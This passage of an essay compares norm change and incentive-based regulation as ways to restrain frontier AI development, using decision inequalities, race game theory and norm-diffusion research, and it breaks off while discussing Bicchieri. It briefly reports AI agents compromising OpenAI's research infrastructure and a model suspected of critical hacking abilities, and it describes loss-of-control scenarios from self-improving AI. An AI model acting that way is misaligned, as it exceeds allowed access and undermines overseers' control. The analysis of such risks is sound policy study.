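# Norm change and incentive-based regulation as ways to restrain AI development

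## What is the difference between changing what developers want and changing what pays?

Norm change and incentive-based regulation are two ways to restrain the development of dangerous AI. Norm change makes developers unwilling to do something because they come to think it is wrong or expect others to condemn them for it. Incentive-based regulation changes what developers stand to gain or lose, through enforceable rules such as taxes, liability for damage, compulsory insurance, licences, and bans backed by penalties. A single measure often does some of each.

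The leading AI companies faced a choice in 2026 that shows what each approach acts on. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the most capable level yet reached, can hand more and more of its research to its own AI systems, which write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Once these systems produce work faster than the staff can check it, the developer must decide whether to keep automating or hold back until its checking catches up.

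OpenAI was approaching that point by September. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that AI agents in its research organisation put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, and gave March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. It also conceded that OpenAI has not yet found a safe route to "aligned, full RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors with little or no human work, and "aligned" means that a system reliably does what its developers intend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May, and that human review had become a bottleneck.

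Part of the fear concerns speed. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in its *Technical primer* that faster research could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and to test safeguards against misuse. Anthropic described a slower failure, in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models compounds as they build their successors, until people lose control of them. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, whose authors include senior figures from both companies, added that a modest lead in AI could become a decisive one, and that the prospect of this alone could provoke international conflict. These are forecasts, and AISI stresses that nobody knows how far or how fast the automation will go. It has moved quickly so far. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal research and development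 with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

### The developer's decision rule

A simple inequality describes the choice. The developer proceeds if

G + F > N + H + (p × L)

Here G is the private gain from going ahead, and F is the loss the developer avoids by not falling behind its rivals. N is the norm cost, meaning the developer's own moral reluctance plus the social sanctions it expects. H is the harm the developer itself expects to suffer, and p × L is the expected legal penalty, where p is the probability of incurring a penalty and L is its size. Every term compares going ahead now with waiting until the developer can check the results.

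H covers only the developer's own losses. If automated research ended in a disaster that did a thousand times as much damage to the world as to the company, nearly all of that damage would be missing from the sum. Conscience, other people's disapproval or the law can bring it into the sum, and both norm change and incentive-based regulation aim to do that.

| Term | Effect of norm change | Effect of incentive-based regulation |
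|---|---|---|
| Private gain (G) | Little direct effect | Taxes lower it; subsidies for safer work make waiting more attractive |
| Falling behind (F) | Falls if rivals adopt the norm too | Falls if the rule binds rivals too |
| Norm cost (N) | Rises: this is the main target | May rise or fall, depending on how people take the rule |
| Own expected harm (H) | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
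| Legal penalty (p × L) | Staff who share the norm report breaches, which raises p | Rises: this is the main target |

In an invented example, a developer's private gain from proceeding is 35 and the loss it avoids (F) is 50, for a total of 85. A norm cost of 10, an expected harm of 20, and a 10% chance of a penalty of 100 add up to 40 against proceeding, so the developer proceeds. Tripling the norm cost to 30 would raise the total against to 60, and raising the chance of the penalty to 50% instead would raise it to 80. Neither change is enough to stop the developer, but both together bring the total to 100, and it stops. With the original norm cost and penalty, the developer would also stop if its rivals held back, because F would fall to zero, leaving a gain of 35 against a total of 40.

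The inequality simplifies real decisions. Nobody can put reliable figures on its terms, and a company is made up of people whose consciences differ. Some norms, such as taboos, also keep people from considering an act at all instead of just adding to its cost, so the inequality can represent them only as a norm cost larger than any realistic gain.

Some moral reasons favor automating AI research rather than waiting. One of OpenAI's stated reasons for building an automated researcher is that it could also do safety research. Someone who believes this may feel no reluctance to automate, and may even feel a duty to. A campaign that only made such a person care more about safety could leave their decision unchanged or make them more likely to automate. The norm would have to be specifically against automating research that nobody can check.

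### Extrinsic and intrinsic measures

Baum (2017) drew this distinction well before these companies faced the choice. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* divides the means of influencing AI researchers into extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures come from outside the research community and are either constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or incentives, which encourage or discourage them. Because these measures are meant for people who would rather not comply, they generally require ways to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to build beneficial AI. Baum's examples include cultivating social norms among researchers, sending messages through people they respect, and stigmatizing AI that is not beneficial.

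At the time most proposals were extrinsic. Baum held that intrinsic measures matter at least as much, partly because people's reactions to an extrinsic measure can decide whether it works. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. In the inequality, p is close to zero and the norm cost accounts for nearly all the compliance. Baum's opposite example is a constitutional amendment against flag burning, which some people believe would lead to more flag burning by making it a protest against repression. The norm cost would then be negative for protesters, because breaking the rule would earn them admiration.

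According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Baum worries that AI researchers who resent a regulation will look for ways around it, so he recommends using intrinsic methods, either alone or combined with extrinsic ones.

The evidence for this is thin. Baum had little research on AI developers, so he borrowed his cases from other fields, and the flag-burning case involves a common belief in a law that does not exist. The dog owners are better evidence, but an owner who breaks the law avoids only a minute of unpleasant work, while a frontier developer that holds back may give up a lead worth billions. The example shows that a norm can get people to obey a weakly enforced law when they would gain little by breaking it, but not what happens when G and F are very large.

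Some of the measures Baum lists as intrinsic also work through external incentives. One is to recruit allies who want safe AI, such as car manufacturers and the military, because researchers want to satisfy them to get their funding. A measure that fits the label better is to have researchers say publicly that they care about safety, then remind them when they fall short. Their discomfort at the mismatch between their words and actions may lead them to hold the view they professed.

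### Lessig's four regulators

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, had already drawn a finer division, between law, social norms, the market and architecture. Architecture is the physical or technical make-up of the world, which allows some acts and blocks others. In a passage from his book *Code*, quoted in *What things regulate?*, he pictured the regulated person as a "pathetic dot" under pressure from all four. *The New Chicago School* (Lessig, 1998) set out to combine economic accounts of regulation with accounts that start from norms, and *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) discussed the regulation of the internet.

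For a developer about to automate its research, law might be a licence condition, and norms might be the opinions of other researchers. The market sets the price of computing power and the reward for a better model. Architecture determines what the AI agents can reach, as in GovAI's proposal that automated research should run on networks cut off from the internet.

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are an example of restraint through architecture. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the container service that its training used (software that runs programs in separate compartments) and restored it with heavy restrictions. Researchers could not run their old workflows, regardless of what they wanted or what paid, and the computing power going into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by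 rewarding successful attempts, fell sharply. On August 7, OpenAI further restricted work on a model named Astra after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the processors allotted to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restrictions had blocked one activity without changing the rewards for related ones, and OpenAI concluded that computing power stays valuable under new controls and flows into other uses.

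Baum would class law, and most of what Lessig means by markets and architecture, as extrinsic measures. Norms are harder to classify. Lessig's norms act on the dot from outside, as a fine does, so his scheme has no obvious place for a scruple that only one researcher holds. Both writers think the forces depend heavily on one another. "Each can support or oppose the others", Lessig wrote, and *Lessig's Thesis*, a summary of his work, says that regulation is more effective if breaking it brings social exclusion as well as legal penalties. The inequality represents this combined effect by adding N to p × L. Adding them assumes that a higher penalty doesn't change the norm cost, and Baum's flag burners are a reason to doubt that.

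### Beliefs, values, expectations and payoffs

Distinguishing a developer's beliefs, values, social expectations and payoffs makes the hard cases easier. Its beliefs are about what will happen, such as how likely a model is to hide faults in its successor's code. Its values determine how much it cares about what happens, and on whose behalf. Its social expectations are about what other people do, what they approve of and how they will react. Its payoffs are the money, power, safety and freedom it actually gains or loses.

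Evidence of danger changes beliefs. If an audit finds such hidden faults, a developer that cares only about itself revises H upwards, since the faults might ruin its own products. One that also cares about strangers feels more moral reluctance too, so the audit affects it more, though its values have not changed. The journalist Kelsey Piper relies on the difference between beliefs and values in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026). She argues that the public does not know how far the companies mean to automate their research and would try to stop them if it did. On this view, the necessary values are already widespread, but people lack information.

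People inside the companies have plenty of information, but it has not been enough to hold the companies back. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown on the same day that the company published its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays. His alarm did not change F. OpenAI had already written in *Built for broad benefit* that the incentives around commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". Anthropic says it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do so too, and that whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead. If that is sincere, F is the deciding term in its choice. However, Anthropic risks little by saying this while no system exists to verify such a pause. Game theory studies when competition of this kind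 defeats a wish to hold back.

Social sanctions are incentives that norms create. A researcher who sees nothing wrong with unchecked automation may still refuse to work on it because her colleagues would shun her. The norm has changed her incentives but not her values. Baum lists stigma among the intrinsic measures, but for this researcher it fits his description of an incentive, which works on people who do not want to comply. Stigma still belongs in the norm cost, because it lasts only as long as enough other people hold the norm.

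Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* separates shared strategies, norms and rules, which helps mark where norms end and regulation begins. A shared strategy is just what people in a given position do, as when AI companies let agents write their code. A norm adds a "must" or "must not". A rule also adds a fixed sanction for breaking it, such as the loss of a licence.

Norms restrain people through their colleagues' disapproval and, once internalised, through their own belief that the norm is right. Only internalised norms still work in secret, because colleagues cannot shun someone for work they never hear about, and a regulator cannot fine them for it either. This matters a good deal for AI because training runs are, in Anthropic's judgment, far easier to conceal than missile silos.

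A ban changes several terms at once. It adds a penalty, and it lowers F if it also binds rivals. It may also raise the norm cost, because lawmakers publicly condemn the act by passing the ban. A duty to disclose also changes several terms. OpenAI says that it and other companies should be legally required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such a law would penalise companies that didn't disclose, but most of its effect would come from how voters, staff and rival companies responded to the disclosures.

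### What economists mean by "incentive-based"

Legal writers often use "incentive" broadly. *Why Motives Matter*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, describes an incentive as an outside prompt that changes people's behaviour by altering the expected consequences of what they do. That covers a prison sentence as well as a tax credit. Environmental economists usually mean something narrower. In *Economics and the Environment*, Goodstein, Wong and Polasky (2025) apply "incentive-based regulation" to pollution taxes and cap-and-trade systems, which put a price on pollution, and contrast these with "command-and-control" rules. *Incentive-Based Regulation*, a chapter from an older edition of the same textbook, gives the example of a tax that charges a power station $200 for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. Under cap-and-trade, the government issues a limited number of permits and lets firms buy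 and sell them.

Texts differ on what counts as an economic incentive. *Environmental Regulation*, a set of course notes, includes liability alongside fees and permits. In AI policy, AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* keeps to a narrower usage, recommending tax credits and government purchasing as a way round political resistance to mandates and prohibitions.

The broad sense of incentive-based regulation suits the developer's decision better, because a tax, a liability claim and a fine for breaking a ban all enter the same inequality. The term can reasonably cover any enforceable rule that changes what an actor gains or loses by an act. The economists' contrast still matters for choosing among such rules. A pollution tax lets the firm with the most to gain keep emitting as long as it pays, which is tolerable when each extra ton does limited damage. A tax on unchecked AI research would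 likewise let the developer with the most to gain from the risk proceed, and a single failure might be irreparable.

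## When does competition defeat a developer's wish to hold back?

The decision rule treats F, the loss a developer avoids by keeping up with its rivals, as fixed. But F depends on what the rivals do, which depends in turn on what they expect the developer to do. Two standard games from game theory cover most of what people mean by an AI race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Trust between labs can therefore prevent a race in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

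### One table, two games

Suppose that two labs each choose whether to slow down or race, with these invented payoffs:

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 8 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 8, B gets −2 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The payoffs already include the danger. Each lab would lose 20 in a catastrophe, and the probability of one is zero if both slow down, 10% if one races and 15% if both race. Each lab's expected loss is therefore 2 if one races and 3 if both do. The labs also divide a market worth 10. They get 5 each if they move at the same pace, and a lone racer gets all 10.

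If lab B slows, lab A gets 8 by racing and 5 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and −2 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 5 each by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down would not solve it, because each lab would gain by breaking the promise.

A gains more from racing when B is already racing (4) than when B is holding back (3). Racing wins A an extra 5 from the market in both cases, so the difference comes from the risk. A's decision to race creates the whole 10% risk if B holds back, but adds only five percentage points if B is already racing. A developer who argues that someone will build the technology anyway is relying on this smaller increase in risk.

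If both labs face a norm cost of 3.5 whenever they race, a lone racer gets 4.5, which is less than the 5 it would get by slowing alongside its rival. But against a racing rival, a lab gets −1.5 by racing and −2 by slowing. Each lab now does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game. The same is true for any norm cost between 3 and 4. Above 4, slowing is better whatever the rival does, so neither lab needs to trust the other. Below 3, both labs still race despite the norm cost.

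An expected fine has the same effect as a norm cost of the same size. A 45% chance of a fine of 10 lowers the payoff from racing by 4.5, so both labs slow. A law could instead make a lone racer compensate its rival, which would discourage racing as a fine does and also protect the lab that held back. The thresholds are again 3 and 4. With a transfer of 5, a lone racer and its rival both end up with 3, so slowing is better whether the other lab slows (5 instead of 3) or races (3 instead of 2).

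A norm works as well as a fine here only if people condemn racing even when the rival is racing too. If colleagues and the public excuse a lab that is only keeping up, the norm penalizes only a lab that races alone. Two racing labs will then keep racing however large the penalty is, because slowing down first would lower a lab's payoff from 2 to −2.

### How much trust an assurance game needs

Anthropic's statement that it expects to pause if other frontier developers verifiably do so too describes an assurance game. In such a game the outcome turns on trust, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out how much of it a company needs. A company compares its average payoff from cooperating with its average payoff from defecting, given the chance it assigns to the other's cooperation. If q is the chance that the rival slows and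 N is the norm cost, a lab in the table slows when

5q − 2(1 − q) > (8 − N)q + (2 − N)(1 − q)

which simplifies to q > 4 − N. With a norm cost of 3.5, a lab slows if it thinks its rival more likely than not to slow. At 3.1 it has to be more than 90% sure. With no norm cost, q would have to exceed 4, which is impossible for a probability. Building trust between companies therefore achieves nothing in the original prisoner's dilemma, and a great deal once a norm or a penalty has brought the game near the point of turning.

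Besides trust, Askell and colleagues list four things that favour cooperation: a larger benefit when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that exploits the others, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates. Regulation and liability mainly reduce what a company gains by cutting corners. They suggest this is the most likely reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they also profit from getting to market early. These pressures are weaker for AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a company cannot pay for damage beyond what it owns.

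They assume that coming first brings a real advantage, but concede that it may not, since later entrants can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes. In that case, a company that raced while others held back would win much less than the whole market, and the prisoner's dilemma could disappear without any norm or law. They also note that repeated dealings make cooperation easier, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Very fast progress would weaken that threat by making the race more like a single round.

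Retaliation also requires companies to notice cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal systems become visible to rivals only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly.

### One lab with a conscience

Norms seldom take hold in every company at once. Suppose Lab A has a norm cost of 5 and Lab B has none. Lab A slows down whatever Lab B does. Lab B races, because its payoff is then 8 rather than 5. The risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to 10%, and Lab A ends with −2 while Lab B gets 8.

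A's restraint has achieved a third of what restraint by both would have, which may still be worthwhile. If a catastrophe would do 20,000 in harm to the rest of the world, lowering its probability by five percentage points is worth 1,000 to everyone else, far more than the 4 in material payoff that A gives up. But A has also raised B's payoff from 2 to 8, which could help B outspend A in the next round.

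Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs and finds that one lab's restraint achieves a similar share of the possible risk reduction. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research that makes its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. In the baseline race, the labs spend 50% of their computing power on this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A common rule holding all three to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of the possible reduction.

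Gan also separates two reasons for racing, which allows a rough comparison between changing labs' values and changing their rewards. Each of the three labs counts only the share of its own danger that falls on itself, which is one third. If each lab counted all of that danger, roughly as if it cared about the others' stakes as much as its own, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. If arriving early no longer helped a lab win the prize, the risk would fall to 12%. Changing rewards lowers the risk more in this case, but when the starting risk is 25%, changing values lowers it more, to about 8% compared with about 10%.

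These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the reward for arriving early so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the industry. Labs that cared about the public as well as each other would slow down further.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

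Labs can choose how many precautions to skip, as well as whether to race or slow down. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

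The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. On the other side, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

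and the risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero once μ reaches *e* × *n*. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own shortcuts are less likely to matter to it. Enmity makes it more dangerous because losing hurts more. A higher μ makes the race safer, since skill then decides the winner and skipping precautions gains little.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when μ is 1:

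| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has reason to cut precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually mean more risk, but adding teams can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

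Of everything in the model, norm change could most directly affect enmity, which measures how much a team cares who wins. With two teams and μ at 1, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If each team knows its own capability, the risk falls only from 67% to 56%.

The result about information depends on the rules of the model, so it is not a general argument against openness between labs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot make agreements or respond to rivals. Under those rules, knowing that a rival is close can only push a team to cut corners. Firms that can retaliate use the same knowledge to police an agreement, which is why hidden capabilities are harmful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Sharing the research itself has a different effect. In Gan's model, labs that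 immediately published every capability finding would slow to the pace of the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, though, labs publish late and only in part, and their work reaches foreign rivals too.

### Races in which developers copy the winners

The teams in *Racing to the precipice* calculate their best move, whereas the developers in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) imitate whoever is doing well. They race in pairs over multiple rounds for a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at a higher speed *s*, but they face a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned.

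Two rivals share the prize whether all developers are safe or all are unsafe. If all are unsafe, they reach it *s* times as fast, but each loses it with probability *r*. When the prize is so large that other earnings are negligible, developers as a group do better with safety if *r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

If safe and unsafe developers each meet both kinds of rival equally often, a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much on average before allowing for speed (*s*) and the risk of disaster (*r*). Safety therefore spreads by imitation only if *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

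At a speed of 1.5, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would all do better if everyone were safe, but they drift toward unsafe development. At a 60% risk, for example, a wholly unsafe population earns 0.6 for every 1 that a safe population earns. But an unsafe developer in a mixed population earns 1.8 for every 1 that a safe one earns, so others copy it. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that safety spreads without help. Han and colleagues conclude that below 33%, skipping precautions is better for the group and regulation would do harm.

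That last conclusion needs care because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. They checked that the results hold when racers share the losses from a disaster, but the measure still excludes people outside the race. A 30% chance of a disaster that killed bystanders would hardly justify deregulation.

The length of the race also matters. In a long race, steady earnings along the way count for more than the final prize, and safe developers do well even at a 60% risk. Developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move also do well, using a strategy that sustains cooperation in many repeated games. Copying doesn't help in a short race, because by the time a developer copies an unsafe rival, the rival already has the lead that decides the prize.

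In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) then let safe developers punish unsafe rivals or reward safe ones. Punishing a rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to share knowledge, slows it in the next round but also slows the punisher. Rewarding a rival speeds it up but slows the rewarder. Developers therefore need to see what a rival did before they can do either.

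Punishment strong enough to stop an unsafe developer altogether makes safety competitive throughout the 33% to 78% range, even if the punisher loses as much speed as its target. Weaker punishment works only towards the top of that range. Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. A reward that adds 3 to a rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's lowers the upper threshold from 78% to 44%. Rewarders still stay rare, because developers who accept rewards without giving any do better. Safe developers displace the rewarders, unsafe developers then displace the safe ones, and the cycle begins again.

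When the risk is below 33%, very effective punishment suppresses unsafe development that would have left the developers better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They recommend rewards, which do not have this drawback, when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the danger is clearly high. This advice makes sense if the worst outcome is a developer losing its own investment, but if it is a catastrophe for everyone, uncertainty about the danger is a reason to accept some over-regulation.

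There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played rival companies. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of losing everything after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

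The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The rival's last move did. For a player who had just chosen safely and was level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data afterwards and warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect. Online volunteers playing for small sums also differ greatly from a company's board. Still, the players behaved more like people in an assurance game, who match what the other side does, than like people who always take the bigger payoff.

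### A race that endangers the racers

A prisoner's dilemma requires racing to pay even after the racer has counted the danger to itself. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argues that this is far from obvious for AI. She compares three games in which building costs a player 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In what she calls a suicide race, any building at all destroys everything both players have. In the safety-or-suicide race, building destroys everything with a probability of 50%, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. Her stakes give these payoffs:

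| Game | Neither builds | One builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 each | Builder 9, other −10 | −1 each |
| Suicide race | 0 each | Builder −11, other −10 | −11 each |
| Safety-or-suicide race, 50% risk | 0 each | Builder −1, other −10 | −6 each |

Only the arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the suicide race, neither player gains by building, whatever the other does. At a 50% risk of destruction, the players are in an assurance game, where each wants to build if the other builds and to refrain if the other refrains. With the same stakes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 45% and an assurance game from 45% to 90%. Above 90%, neither player has a reason to build.

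The table of the two labs changes in the same way. If a catastrophe reduced each lab's payoff by 60 instead of 20, a lone racer would get 4, less than the 5 from mutual restraint, and the labs would be in an assurance game. If the reduction were above 100, each lab would do best to slow down whatever its rival did. In the decision rule, a large enough H can stop a race without any norm or penalty. Grace compares this to the whole world not eating sand, which requires only widespread knowledge that it's a bad idea.

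One reply is that few developers put the danger anywhere near 45%. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%. With the stakes she assumes, that would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. But she says she made those stakes up, and under them extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times as bad, the lower threshold drops from 45% to about 8%. The upper threshold stays at 90% because, in her game, a second builder adds no danger if the other side is going to build anyway. Making extinction look worse can therefore keep two cautious rivals from starting, but it gives neither a reason to stop once the other has started.

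Others reply that it matters who wins, because if a rival would use powerful AI badly, even a slim chance of building it first could be worth a large risk. Grace answers with a model in which a player divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of its safety work also benefits its opponent. In her example, the opponent puts everything into speed, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and full commitment to safety reduces the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero. The player should still put everything into safety, because making the opponent's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning. She admits that the model is crude and that plausible changes to its numbers can reverse the answer. The result also depends on the opponent using the player's safety research.

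*Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly attacks the premise, describing the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of those who favour racing to artificial general intelligence. It argues that they overestimate the benefits of racing and overlook how racing makes opponents more likely to race. That second effect is decisive in an assurance game, because each side sees the other's preparations as evidence of the bad intentions it feared.

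Shared danger does not guarantee restraint, however. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and that they needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have tested the bomb to prevent a Nazi monopoly. The race could have continued despite the danger to everyone because the probability of disaster was low enough and the enmity high enough.

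### The last holdout

Even if most developers come to want restraint, a holdout may not, and whether that matters depends on how many actors can do the damage. Bostrom discusses changing what people want, which he calls "preference modification". His least hopeful case is a technology that lets almost anyone cause mass destruction. Some people will always want to, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and he calls them the "apocalyptic residual". If one of them is enough to destroy civilisation, persuading all the others would not prevent it.

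Even a very persuasive campaign is unlikely to win over every actor when there are many of them. If it has a 99% chance of persuading each actor, independently of the rest, its chance of persuading them all is 95% with five actors, 37% with a hundred and 0.004% with a thousand.

Bostrom suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause a catastrophe, might reduce the risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or a hundred thousand, so halving their number is unlikely to bring it below the level needed for a catastrophe. Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom, proposes shrinking the group through deradicalisation, which has the same problem. Penalties also do little to deter people who do not mind being caught. Bostrom concludes that this kind of danger calls for policing that stops people before they act.

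A different problem arises when many ordinary people each do a little damage for a small gain. Bostrom imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it some share of their annual income, but ruins civilisation if half the world takes it. If people became twice as altruistic, resisting gains of up to 2% of income instead of 1%, they would avert disaster only where the gain was between 1% and 2%. As with the two labs, strengthening the norm changes the outcome only if it crosses a threshold.

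Norm change is more promising where a few powerful actors hold the dangerous capability. Bostrom points out that a nuclear standoff would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He adds that winning over a few governments is difficult, but easier than winning over nearly every would-be mass murderer. Frontier AI fits this description as long as only a few organisations can afford to train the most capable models. One holdout can still keep the race going, as Lab B does, but the others know who it is and can bargain with it, shame it or ask a government to fine it.

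That advantage may be temporary. A new technology often needs rare skills and equipment at first and becomes easier to use later. Bostrom gives the example of a dangerous biological technique that only specialists in certain laboratories could carry out in its first few years. Screening applicants to those laboratories could lower the risk during that period, and would give governments time to prepare other defences before the technique spread.

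## How could a norm against dangerous AI development form and spread?

A large enough social penalty for dangerous AI development can end a race between developers, but a legislature can't set that penalty the way it sets a fine. The penalty exists only while enough people disapprove of dangerous AI development, expect others to disapprove too, and show their disapproval. Political scientists, philosophers and sociologists have studied how such norms take hold, mostly in fields far from AI.

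### Emergence, cascade and internalisation

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of an international norm into three stages. During emergence, campaigners, or norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments to accept a new standard of conduct. If they persuade enough governments, a cascade follows, in which others adopt the norm to belong, look legitimate and keep other countries' esteem. At the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as most now do with women's right to vote.

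Women's suffrage spread much faster after the first twenty countries had adopted it. Reaching that number took from 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, until 1930, and all twenty countries faced strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some without any such pressure. The first twenty made up roughly a third of the world's states at the time, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade, or rapid spread from state to state, rarely begins before a norm reaches that share. They call this a tentative hypothesis, and concede that nobody has explained why norms tip or can predict when one will.

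It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. In the campaign against land mines, a country that neither made nor used mines was not critical, but France and Britain made them, and their support may have helped set off the cascade of 1997. By this test, few governments are critical to frontier AI. A third of the world's states could condemn recursive self-improvement without any of them hosting a frontier developer. The land-mine norm spread and did some good even though the United States refused to adopt it, because each army that gave up mines made some fields safer, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI is no safer from a catastrophe that starts elsewhere.

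Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear, specific norms tend to do better than vague ones, and that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when the causal chain is short. They suggest this is why norms against smoking grew stronger once people knew that it harmed bystanders. A chatbot that injures a child fits this pattern much better than a model that hides a fault in its successor's code. Campaigners may therefore find it easier to build a norm against harmful AI products than one against unchecked automated research, and a developer could follow the first norm while still violating the second.

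A norm can exist before it changes anyone's behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink look for early signs of a norm in people's excuses, since nobody needs to justify breaking a rule that no one recognises. The United States showed that it recognised the emerging norm against landmines when it explained why it had to keep using them in South Korea. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise cite competition to explain why they have not held back, which suggests that they already feel some expectation of restraint, although the norm is weak as long as people accept the excuse.

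### What people expect of one another

Private disapproval of a practice often doesn't change people's behavior. Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the opening chapter of her book on social norms, describes a society in which bribes are common even though many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it. An observer who knew that someone condemned bribery could not predict from this whether that person would pay a bribe.

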